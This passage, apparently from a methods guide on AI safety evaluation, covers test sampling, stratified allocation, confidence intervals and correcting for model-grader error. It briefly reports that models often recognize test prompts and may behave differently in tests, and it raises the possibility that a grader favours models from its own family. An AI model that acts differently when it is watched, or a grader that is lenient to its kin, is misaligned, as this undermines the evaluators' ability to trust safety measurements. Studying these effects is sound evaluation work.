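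| Image set | Area flagged, marked images | Area flagged, unmarked images | False positive rate for whole images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO (photographs) | 92.5% | 18.6% | 1.4% |
| DiffusionDB (generated) | 92.3% | 18.5% | 0.9% |
| DALL-E 3 (generated) | 95.2% | 16.8% | Not reported |
| WikiArt (paintings) | 93.3% | 19.5% | 3.9% |

Photographs and DiffusionDB images have nearly the same results in the first two columns. Paintings stand out in the last column, where the same threshold produces four times as many false alarms as on DiffusionDB. A developer who had set the threshold on generated images alone would have missed this. The difference doesn't show up in recall either, because the reader found the watermark in every marked image from all three sets.

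The two generated sets differ from each other more than DiffusionDB differs from photographs, possibly because of image size. A typical MS-COCO photograph of 640 by 480 pixels holds 30 complete blocks, while a DALL-E 3 image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels holds 100, so results for DALL-E 3 images vary less by chance. When the researchers cropped away up to half of each image, the watermark survived best in the DALL-E 3 and WikiArt images, which they attribute to their larger size.

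Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *WaterFlow*, compared nine watermarks on 100 images from each of three sets. Without any changes to the images, seven of the nine had an average detection probability of at least 98.8% on every set. Strong JPEG compression (quality 50 out of 100) separated them more. The table shows recall for seven of the methods after compression:

| Watermark | Photographs | Generated images | Paintings |
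|---|---|---|---|
| VINE | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TrustMark | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| WaterFlow | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| RivaGAN | 100% | 93% | 98% |
| DwtDctSvd | 75% | 88% | 80% |
| Tree-Ring | 57% | 70% | 66% |
| SSL | 25% | 42% | 26% |

The kind of image made no measurable difference for the strongest watermarks. RivaGAN did worst on generated images, and the three weakest methods did best on them. With only 100 images per set, a gap of a few points isn't evidence of a real difference, and even Tree-Ring's 13-point gap between photographs and generated images could be chance. RivaGAN's drop on generated images is more credible because the earlier results that Bulychev and colleagues reproduce show the same pattern, with 98.4% for photographs, 89.8% for generated images and 99.0% for paintings.

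Recall figures from different methods are comparable only if their false positive rates are similar. Shukla and colleagues counted an image as marked by WaterFlow, Tree-Ring or ZoDiac (another of the nine) if the calculated detection probability was above 90%. Even if those probabilities are valid, this threshold allows false alarms on up to 10% of unmarked images. Google's team compares watermarks at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

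A larger benchmark, *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), tested 32 watermarks on five image sets and found that their ranking stayed largely the same, although scores were slightly higher at larger resolutions. These results suggest that a developer can pick a good watermark from published comparisons, but predicting its recall is harder, so the developer still has to measure its error rates on the images it will mark.

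The recall of a good watermark thus depends little on whether an image is synthetic or natural. The false positive rate varies more, and for MELB it differs most clearly between paintings and all other images. Detectors, by contrast, look for differences between synthetic and natural images, so they do worst when those differences are small, as in photorealistic fabrications and lightly edited photographs.

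### A minimum set of slices

A test of either tool should report at least these slices, with recall and the false positive rate shown separately in each:

| Property | Minimum slices | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Camera photographs, generated images, paintings and drawings. For detectors, split AI images into openly shared art and images presented as real | OmniAID scored 93.7% on AI art and 62.5% on circulating news images |
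| Texture | Mostly flat and highly textured | Flat areas hide a watermark poorly and can trigger false alarms |
| Resolution | Small and large, in pixels | BitMind's detector fell from an AUROC of 93.6% to 79.9% when images were scaled down |
| Extent of AI content | Whole image and local edit, with the original of each edited photograph | The best system got 8 of 20 pairs right |
| Sharing | Original file and the copy that each relevant platform delivers | The DINOv3 classifier's recall fell from 93.0% to 71.2% |

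Evaluators need separate collections of images for the first property, but they can create most of the other slices from the same files. They can scale down each image, upload it to a platform and download the result. Any change in the score then comes from the processing, just as it comes from the filler when evaluators add filler to a fixed request.

Suppose evaluators choose three sources and two levels of texture, with 200 images in each of the six combinations, or 1,200 images in total. Testing each image at two resolutions, before and after sharing, takes 4,800 runs but no new images. Another 200 photographs with local edits would cover the remaining property. To test a watermark, the evaluators also need an unmarked copy of every image, because a watermark's false positive rate can differ between slices even when its recall doesn't.

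The report should also state how the tool resizes or crops images before scoring them. Both detector studies ran Effort on WildRF, using versions trained on images from the same generator. Effort correctly accepted 18% of the genuine photographs in Zhou's study and 72% in Yu's. Differences in training or in how the images were prepared could explain the gap, and either would change which slices look weak.

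Testing 200 images per slice is enough to estimate recall fairly well, but not to confirm a very low false positive rate. By the same calculation that gave 299 prompts for a 1% limit on harmful responses, confirming a false positive rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 unmarked images with no false alarms. If the claim covers both flat drawings and photographs, the test needs about 3,000 unmarked images of each.

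## Drawing the test sample and deciding its size

An evaluator can find 3,000 unmarked photographs in an afternoon, but finding 3,000 prompts that resemble what people send to a particular assistant is much harder. Many safety tests therefore rely on a convenience sample, meaning cases chosen because they were easy to get.

### Where convenience samples come from

Public benchmarks are the most common source of test samples. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that widely used sets of harmful requests contain only 100 to 500 prompts, mostly short, repetitive, single-message and in English. Researchers often cut these sets down further, to as few as 40 prompts, with little or no record of how they chose them. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks their designers had defined in advance, and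 that 89% use fixed data, which can't reflect changes in use.

Reusing public data is especially misleading if the system under test is a guard classifier trained on the same sources. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. The classifiers' AUROC was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher on held-out prompts from the training datasets than on a dataset left out of training.

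Templates, which are fixed sentences with slots to fill in, and language models are also cheap sources of prompts. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), a study of political prompts, people ranked prompts by how likely a human was to have written them. Real prompts came first 39% of the time, model-written ones 36% and templated ones 25%.

Model-written prompts can each look convincing but be too similar as a set. *RealityTest* (2026) collected questions that people ask to find out whether they are talking to an AI, and compared them with 100 machine-generated ones. Measured with embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), the average distance between two questions was 0.85 in the human set and 0.53 in the machine-generated set.

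### The effect of answer format

Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions because a program can grade them easily, but users rarely give an assistant a list of replies to pick from. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models the same 220 questions with and without answer options. Gringras preregistered the main study, on how the software around a model affects its safety scores, by publishing the plan before collecting data. The format experiment came later, and Gringras describes it as exploratory, though its design was also fixed in advance.

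| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (resisting pressure to agree with the user) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (avoiding social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge, control) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

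The models looked safer on all three safety tests when they answered in their own words. But a program read the multiple-choice answers while a language model graded the open-ended ones, so the differences combine the effects of format and grading. A grader that was lenient about everything would also have raised the control scores, but each test had its own grading instructions, so the grader could still have been lenient on the safety tests alone.

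The multiple-choice scores weren't entirely reliable either. A February account of the same research, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, gave the BBQ score as 83.0%, which made the gap 16.2 points. The October version of the paper gives 94.3%, while the open-ended score is unchanged.

Question format also changed which model scored highest. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 led in multiple choice with 57.1%, but Claude Opus 4.6 led in open-ended answers with 75.0%, 15 points ahead of GPT-5.2. An evaluator choosing between the two models should test them in the format users will see.

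The interface also matters. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) sent 401 benchmark prompts through a chat app and the developer interface. With web search off, answers were less accurate in the app. Turning search on lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points.

### Comparing the sample with real use

The simplest check is to compare each slice's share of the test with its share of logged traffic. In the running example, Swahili makes up 10% of the test but 40% of use. Evaluators can estimate a slice's share of traffic by labelling a random sample of logged prompts. For a slice that makes up 10% of traffic, 1,000 prompts are enough to estimate its share to within about 2 percentage points.

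The logs should be recent. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT often varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. Outsiders without logs can use the public WildChat collection from 2023 and 2024, but forecasts based on it were off from the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent traffic.

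Comparing shares only reveals differences in properties that somebody thought to list. To find other differences, evaluators can train a classifier to tell test prompts from real ones. They take equal numbers of each, convert them to embeddings, train the classifier on one part and measure its AUROC on the rest. A score near 50% means the classifier found no difference, although a better classifier might.

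If a classifier scores high at picking out test prompts, evaluators should check which features distinguish them. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean web-browsing benchmark, includes 300 verified questions and 100 synthetic ones. A classifier separated the two with an AUROC of 88.7%, mostly because the synthetic questions were longer and covered a different mix of categories, both of which evaluators can fix.

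Simulated users probably can't be made perfectly realistic. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 20 language models acting as users, and a simple classifier distinguished their behaviour from real people's with 95% to nearly 100% accuracy.

The models under test can often tell test cases from real use too. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of the traditional test cases as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Typical clues were exam-style questions and requests for a file with a particular name. This is a safety problem as well as a statistical one, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it.

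A classifier borrowed from another project can't replace one trained on the evaluator's own prompts and logs. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined classifiers that use a model's internal activity to distinguish tests from real use. The classifiers labelled every prompt from the AdvBench and HarmBench safety tests as real use, because they had mostly learned to recognize the format of other benchmarks.

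For adversarial prompts, the relevant comparison is with real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so for now only companies with their own logs can make this comparison properly.

### Building a stratified sample

In a stratified sample, evaluators choose how many cases to draw from each slice, then sample each slice separately. Suppose they can test another 2,000 prompts in the running example.

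The testers first set a minimum number of cases for every slice, here 300, which is just enough to show a failure rate below 1% if no case fails. Slices with more severe harms should have a lower tolerated failure rate and therefore a higher minimum. Published benchmarks give little help in setting minimums by severity. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those 36 justify the levels in a principled way.

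The four floors use up 1,200 prompts. The other 800 go where they most reduce the uncertainty in the overall rate. A classical rule called Neyman allocation gives each slice a number of cases proportional to

w_g × √(R_g × (1 − R_g))

where w_g is the slice's share of deployment and R_g is its failure rate. The square root measures how much the results vary within the slice. It is largest when half the responses fail. Short Swahili prompts score 0.3 × √(0.08 × 0.92) = 0.081, and short English prompts score 0.035. The Swahili slice therefore gets more than twice as many of the extra prompts, despite having fewer users.

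The last column below shows the 95% margin of error on the overall deployment rate of 4.85%, treating the slice rates as known:

| Design | English, short | English, long | Swahili, short | Swahili, long | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 1,600 | 200 | 150 | 50 | ±1.73 |
| Proportional to use | 1,000 | 200 | 600 | 200 | ±0.90 |
| Neyman, no floor | 413 | 164 | 954 | 469 | ±0.75 |
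| Floor of 300, then Neyman | 465 | 366 | 681 | 488 | ±0.79 |

The floor widens the margin here by only 0.04 points and more than doubles the number of long English prompts. For long Swahili prompts, the confidence interval shrinks from 10–34% in the original test to roughly 17–24%. *TS-Neyman* (2026), which develops a version of this rule, warns that optimizing for a single average can leave small or low-variance groups with too few samples, and also recommends minimum quotas.

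Evaluators don't know the failure rates beforehand, so they estimate them from a small pilot. A pilot of 20 long English prompts has a 67% chance of showing no failures. If it shows none, the formula gives a spread of zero and assigns the slice no extra cases. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Cai and Rafi that a small pilot can make Neyman allocation less efficient than an equal split.

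The allocation procedure in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) guards against this by setting minimums for each slice's estimated spread and number of cases. Another remedy is to add half a failure and one case to each pilot result, a correction that Williams and colleagues use for categories with no failures. Zero failures in 20 cases then becomes 0.5/21, or 2.4%, close to the true rate of 2%.

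Stratifying the sample often improves precision only modestly. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports tests of language models in which equal and proportional allocation reduced squared error to about 91% of that from simple random sampling, and an approximate Neyman rule reduced it to about 84%. The better reason to stratify a safety test is to get a usable result for every slice.

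The last step is to reweight the results. The new sample deliberately includes many difficult prompts, so its raw failure rate would be about 8.1%. Multiplying each slice's failure rate by its deployment share and adding the results, as at the start, brings the estimate back to 4.85%.

This multiplication is worth checking by hand. Yu and colleagues apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, and list expected failures, as a share of all queries, of 1.15% for violence and extremism and 0.12% for sexual content. Their formula and inputs actually give 0.15% and 0.90%, which reverses the order of the two risks.

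### What reweighting cannot repair

Reweighting can't help a slice with no test cases, such as the French prompts in the running example, because there is no measured failure rate to multiply.

Weighting by language and length also can't correct for differences between test prompts and users' prompts inside a slice. Suppose that short Swahili prompts fail 5% of the time when the wording is formal and 20% when it is slang. If 80% of the test prompts are formal, the slice's measured rate is 8%, as in the running example. If only 40% of users' prompts are formal, the real rate is 14%, and the overall deployment rate is 6.65% instead of 4.85%.

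Evaluators who suspect such a difference can split the slice again. Where privacy rules allow, it is better to draw the slice's prompts at random from real Swahili traffic, because the proportion of slang will then be about right even if nobody thought of it.

### How many clean cases are enough

If a system fails at rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

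upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The exact formula gives the earlier figure of 299 clean cases for a 1% limit, along with these other minimums:

| To show a rate below | One slice | 12 slices |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 1,788 |
| 1% | 299 | 3,588 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 35,940 |

These numbers assume that the test finds no failures, and a plan that requires this will reject good systems. A system that fails on 0.1% of prompts in every slice, a tenth of the 1% limit, has a 74% chance of getting through 299 cases without a failure in one slice, but only a 3% chance of doing so in all 12.

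Allowing for a few failures from the start is more sensible. Evaluators can still show that the failure rate is below 1% with one failure in 473 cases or two in 628. If they use 628 cases in each of the 12 slices, or 7,536 in total, the same system passes all 12 about 73% of the time. They have to fix the number of cases and the number of allowed failures before testing. Otherwise they could keep adding cases until the result happened to pass.

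Comparing two models takes even more prompts. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 prompts per model. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance would be less than a quarter.

### A small test worked through

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, from September 2026, describes a small test that an independent researcher ran on a laptop in about two hours. The researcher sampled 100 HarmBench prompts in proportion to the sizes of the benchmark's three subsets. A translation model put the prompts into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, Llama 3.1 8B answered them, and a small guard classifier graded the answers.

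The test dropped 25 copyright prompts because they measured ability rather than safety. The model could recite English song lyrics, for instance, but couldn't write fluent Yoruba. As mentioned earlier, the remaining 75 prompts produced no unsafe responses in English and 35 out of 375 in the other languages.

The model failed on none of the 75 English prompts, but its true failure rate in English could still be as high as 3.9%, so the test can't show that the rate is below 2%. Most of the failures in other languages occurred on the 25 prompts that supplied extra context. With no English failures on those 25, the true rate for such prompts could still be as high as 11%.

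The other result looks more precise than it is, because the 375 prompts are the same 75 requests, each translated five times. A request that is unusually good at getting past the model's safeguards can produce five failures. The paper's significance test, which gives a p-value of 0.0013, treats all 450 responses as independent.

A fairer comparison takes one language at a time and pairs each prompt with its translation. Eight prompts failed in Swahili but not in English, and none did the reverse. If language made no difference, each mismatch would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all eight going against Swahili would be 1 in 256. Multiplying by five to account for the number of languages raises this to about 2%. The evidence therefore still supports the finding that the model did worse outside English, although the grader's errors and the machine translations could account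 for part of the difference.

### Related prompts and repeated runs

Paraphrases cause the same problem as translations. Kaur uses a standard correction called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of prompts in each family of variants, and ρ is the correlation between their results, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The effective sample size is the total number of prompts divided by the design effect. With ten paraphrases per family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. If 299 such prompts produce no failures, the effective sample size is about 157, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.9%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends using a statistical model of the families to calculate the final bound.

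In the extreme case, an expert sends a hundred probes and adjusts each one in response to the last. Kaur counts all hundred as a single trial. A second trial would need a fresh start, with a different person or random seed.

Repeated runs of one prompt are also related, but they are still necessary because most models choose words partly at random. Encarnación and colleagues ran each prompt three times and got inconsistent responses for up to 21% of prompts. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single run misclassifies 7.6% of prompts as safe or unsafe, and recommended at least three runs per prompt. Setting the model's randomness to zero reduced the problem but did not remove it.

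How to combine the runs depends on the claim. Suppose a prompt produces harmful help 20% of the time. A single run has an 80% chance of missing the problem. An ordinary user who sends the prompt once faces a 20% risk, so a claim about ordinary use should average over the runs. An attacker who can try ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once, so a claim about misuse should count any failure within a stated number of attempts.

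Reports need to state whether they counted prompts or responses. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model. The card reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five harmful responses, the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

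Adding new prompts improves an estimate of the average failure rate more than rerunning the same ones. If the correlation between runs of the same prompt is 0.7, running 300 prompts three times each gives 900 responses but an effective sample size of only 375. An evaluator who can collect 900 responses and has enough suitable prompts will get a more precise estimate from 900 different prompts, with repeated runs on a random subset to measure how much the responses vary.

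## Checking the grader in each slice

Each of these responses still needs a label. Human graders are slow and expensive, so evaluators usually have a language model assign the labels and people check a small part of them. If the model makes more mistakes in some slices than in others, the results can show a safety gap that doesn't exist or hide one that does.

Two numbers describe its mistakes. Sensitivity is another name for recall, here the share of truly unsafe responses that the grader labels unsafe. Specificity is 100% minus the false positive rate, or the share of truly safe responses that it labels safe. "Truly" here means in the judgement of careful human labellers. The failure rate that the grader reports is then

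observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The first term counts the failures it catches and the second counts its false alarms. Some invented cases show the effect:

| Slice | True rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5% | 95% | 99% | 5.7% |
| Swahili, with more false alarms | 5% | 95% | 93% | 11.4% |
| Swahili, with more misses | 10% | 50% | 99% | 5.9% |

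A grader that raises extra false alarms in Swahili can make a model look twice as dangerous in Swahili as in English when it is equally safe in both. If the grader instead misses more failures in Swahili, the model can look about equally safe in both languages even though it fails twice as often in Swahili.

### Disagreement between graders and people

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the ten-language exercise by government institutes, the automated grader and the human annotators disagreed in more than 5% of cases in six languages. The rates were 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean.

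The most common cause of disagreement was a response that opened with a warning and then helped. One user asked about DNA testing a lock of a named person's hair. The model explained what the test would require and advised consulting a lawyer. The grader accepted this because it was factual and included a warning, but the human annotator rejected it because the tone and detail seemed to endorse the test. In Telugu, the grader accepted step-by-step instructions for a deepfake advertising campaign because they ended with a section on ethics.

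These disagreement rates can't be used directly as error rates for safety, because the annotators also judged whether each response was a refusal. In French, the annotators and the grader agreed on acceptability 97% of the time, so most of the 8.3% disagreement was probably about refusals.

The Japanese team published more detailed counts for 400 responses from each of the two tested models:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
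|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 (20.3%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| Unacceptable according to the grader | 41 (10.3%) | 11 (2.8%) |
| Sensitivity | 51% | 37% |
| Specificity | 100% | 100% |
| Agreement on acceptability | 90% | 95% |

The grader agreed with people more often on Model 2, but it missed a larger share of that model's failures. Agreement has the same weakness as plain accuracy for image detectors. A grader that accepted every response would have agreed with people on 92.5% of Model 2's responses while missing every failure.

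The perfect specificity may be an overestimate, because the annotators could see the grader's labels and may have been reluctant to overrule them. Annotators working in Swahili did report some safe responses that the grader had marked unsafe.

In the institutes' later test of AI agents, the organizers kept the graders' labels on a separate sheet. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, found disagreement of 15% to 36% for one grader and 23% to 41% for the other, depending on the language. Swahili, where disagreement had been below 5% in the first exercise, was now among the three languages with the most disagreement, along with Telugu and Hindi. The tasks and graders were also different, so hiding the labels may explain only part of the change.

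The two graders were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter in Mandarin. An evaluator who relied on them would therefore have underestimated how safe the agents were in Mandarin compared with most other languages.

### A newer grader

Zhang and colleagues got better results than the joint exercise, using GPT-5.2 as the grader. Two of them checked 300 responses in ten languages. One person's safe-or-unsafe labels matched GPT-5.2's in 93.2% of cases, and the other's in 96.6%. The grader may not be the only reason for the improvement. In the joint exercise, jailbreaking prompts caused the most disagreement in every non-English language where the institutes tested them, and many required the grader to check a specific condition, such as whether a response had leaked a password.

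The check is also too small to establish GPT-5.2's accuracy in any one language. It covered 30 responses per language, of which probably only a few were unsafe. The evaluators agreed with GPT-5.2 on all 30 responses in Arabic, Korean and Swahili, but that result is still consistent with a true disagreement rate of up to 9.5%. They relied on Google Translate for those three languages, and native speakers took part only for Chinese, Thai and Bengali.

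GPT-4o-mini's failure rate rose from 6.6% when GPT-5.2 graded its responses to 9.7% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the same responses, a larger relative increase than for the Grok and DeepSeek models in the comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro also found more failures than GPT-5.2 did in GPT-4o-mini's responses, but fewer in the other two models' responses. GPT-5.2 may be lenient towards models from its own family, although results from one such model are not enough to show this.

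### When the grader can't see the slice

A grader may lack the information needed to tell that a response is unsafe. The same diet advice can suit a healthy adult runner and endanger a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues) tested how much this matters for advice on health and personal finance. Professionals in the two fields wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. OpenAI's o3 model then graded each answer from three AI models with and without the user's profile, on a scale from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe).

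Without a profile, the answers scored about 5 on average, which counts as safe. With the profile of a highly vulnerable user, the same answers scored about 3 on average, which counts as somewhat unsafe. For users with low vulnerability, the scores rose slightly. Adding personal details to the users' questions, as real users might, did not fully close the gap between the scores.

The size of the drop is uncertain because Kempermann and colleagues did not formally validate o3's scores against human labels, and because a long list of hardships might make a model too cautious. But the experiment shows that an evaluator who defines a slice by a property of the user needs to tell the grader about that property, because otherwise the grader will give the same text the same score in every slice.

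### Correcting for a known error rate

Solving the first equation for the true rate gives a correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it this way. The method comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It requires the grader to do better than guessing, which means its sensitivity and specificity must add up to more than 1.

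In the running example, the observed failure rate on long Swahili prompts is 20%. Suppose a model graded those responses with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.98. The corrected rate is

(0.20 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.18 / 0.68 = 26.5%

As a check, take 1,000 such responses, of which 265 are unsafe. The grader correctly flags about 185 of these and wrongly flags about 15 of the 735 safe ones, which gives the observed total of 200 flagged responses.

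The result depends heavily on the sensitivity:

| Sensitivity | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected rate | 37.5% | 31.0% | 26.5% | 23.1% | 20.5% |

If the 0.70 comes from catching 14 of 20 unsafe responses, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.48 to 0.85. With that uncertainty alone, the true rate could be anywhere from 22% to 39%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in all three inputs. Here are its results when the observed rate is 20%, with 50 long Swahili prompts as in the original test or 488 as in the stratified one:

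| Responses graded by the model | Human-labelled unsafe responses | Human-labelled safe responses | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 50 | 10% to 50% |
| 488 | 20 | 50 | 16% to 38% |
| 488 | 100 | 100 | 19% to 34% |

Treating the grader as perfect would have given an interval of 17% to 24% for the 488 responses, which excludes the corrected rate of 26.5%.

The correction needs error rates from the slice itself. Applying the Swahili figures to short English prompts, where the observed rate is 0.5%, gives an impossible true rate of −2.2%, so the grader's specificity must be higher in English than in Swahili.

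Borrowed error rates can also cause errors that are harder to spot. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), graders marked two models' answers to knowledge questions. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one grader's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, because the grader was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. With separate error rates for each model, the interval for the difference ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. The same grader was more reliable in maths, so error rates can differ by subject as well as by model.

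In a slice where failures are rare, it is better to use human labels to measure the failure rate directly, without a model grader. By the criterion of Lee and colleagues, a grader with the error rates in the Swahili example adds a little precision when the true failure rate is 26.5%. If the true rate is 2%, the same number of human labels gives a more precise estimate without the grader, even if the grader labels an unlimited number of responses. About half of the responses it flagged would be false alarms. The next section covers ways to combine human and grader labels.

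### Labelling a subsample in every slice

People should label some responses in every slice the report will mention. A random subsample is the simplest choice, but it contains few unsafe responses if failures are rare. It is often more efficient to sample separately from the responses the grader flagged and those it passed.

Suppose the grader flagged 98 of the 488 long Swahili responses and passed 390. People label 50 of the flagged responses and find 46 unsafe, then label 100 of the passed ones and find 10 unsafe. Scaled up to all 488 responses, that is about 90 unsafe responses among the flagged and 39 among the passed, so the grader's sensitivity is 90/129, or 70%. The raw counts would give 46/56, or 82%, which is too high because people labelled a larger share of the flagged responses.

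The labellers should be native speakers and should record the language of each response. One model in the joint exercise answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. A grader's accuracy on those answers is weak evidence of its accuracy on Telugu text.

People and the grader both need a label for incoherent or irrelevant answers, so that these can be counted separately. The Telugu annotator labelled many responses harmless only because they had nothing to do with the prompt. In the exercise on agents, people could mark such cases "NA" but the graders could not, so the organizers had to leave them out of the disagreement rate.

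Two people should label each response without seeing the grader's label, the name of the tested model or each other's labels, and a third can settle disagreements. The evaluators should report how often the first two disagreed. Korea's four reviewers in the joint exercise often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw a response again. If two careful people disagree on 8% of responses, a grader that differs from each of them on 8% may be as consistent as a person.

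Evaluators who switch to a new grader can check it on the same labelled responses with little extra work. When they test a new version of the model, they need new human labels, because that version may fail in ways that the grader detects more or less reliably.

### When there is no budget for this

Double labelling 150 responses in each of 12 slices takes 3,600 labels, plus any needed to settle disagreements. Evaluators who can't collect that many can still support narrower claims.

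To show that a slice is unsafe, people only need to check the flagged responses. If they confirm that 90 of the 98 flagged responses in the long Swahili slice are unsafe, then at least 18% of the 488 responses were unsafe, however many the grader missed, so this sample exceeded a 2% limit. But the same check can't show that a slice meets a limit, because it doesn't count unsafe responses the grader didn't flag.

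For a slice that appears safe, human labels should go to responses that the grader passed. If people find no failures in a random sample of 149 passed responses, the evaluators can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of the passed responses are unsafe. They then need to add any confirmed failures among the flagged responses.

If nobody has labelled any responses in a slice, the report should give the share that a named grader flagged and not call it a failure rate. It can add a range for the true failure rate, provided it states the assumptions. For long Swahili prompts, a sensitivity between 0.50 and 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 would give a true rate between 20% and 38%. The evaluators shouldn't rank such slices by safety, since a difference between them could come from the grader. Fiedler similarly advises that when a grader performs poorly, evaluators should weaken the claim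 rather than pick the correction that gives the most favourable result.

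## Estimating small slices and identifying the worst one

Even if every label is correct, 10 failures in 50 long Swahili prompts give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 11% to 33%. The earlier range of 10% to 34% came from the Clopper–Pearson method, which is more cautious. The worst of several slices also tends to look worse than it is, because its result usually reflects both a high true failure rate and bad luck.

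### The Wilson interval

The Wilson interval contains every true failure rate that would make the observed result unsurprising. If the true rate were p, the observed rate in n cases would usually fall within 1.96 standard errors of p, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For long Swahili prompts, a true rate of 11.2% has a standard error of 4.5 percentage points, so an observed rate of 20% is only just within reach. The same is true at 33.0%, where the standard error is 6.7 points. Those two rates are the ends of the interval, and the general formula is

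(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here r is the observed rate, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If evaluators repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

Many evaluators use a simpler textbook interval, r ± 1.96√(r(1 − r)/n), which works badly when failures are rare. If a test finds no failures, this interval has zero width, as if the true rate were known to be zero. With a true rate of 2% and 50 cases, a test finds no failures 36% of the time, so the 95% interval contains the true rate only about 64% of the time.

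The problem is milder when failures are common. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests with true rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With 100 cases, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian alternative contained it about as often as stated, even in smaller samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses the Wilson interval for pass/fail results, after tests on synthetic and real evaluation data.

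### Why the worst slice looks worse than it is

Suppose an assistant fails on 5% of prompts in each of 20 slices, and evaluators test 100 prompts per slice. The highest observed rate will average about 9.4% and the lowest about 1.4%, even though the slices are equally safe. The Wilson interval doesn't correct for this, because it assumes the slice wasn't chosen for its result. In 44% of such tests, the worst slice has at least 10 failures, and its 95% interval then excludes the true rate of 5%.

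León and Anderson (2026) explain in *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* that when a subgroup is chosen for its extreme result, its estimate is biased towards the extreme, and an ordinary confidence interval misses the truth too often. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. It is a familiar problem in clinical trials, where researchers search the data for patients whom a treatment harms or helps unusually. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured the same upward bias in AI benchmarks when developers try several configurations and report the best score.

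Chance can also make the wrong slice look worst. If one of the 20 slices has a true failure rate of 10% and the other 19 have a true rate of 5%, the bad slice has the highest observed rate, without a tie, only about half the time.

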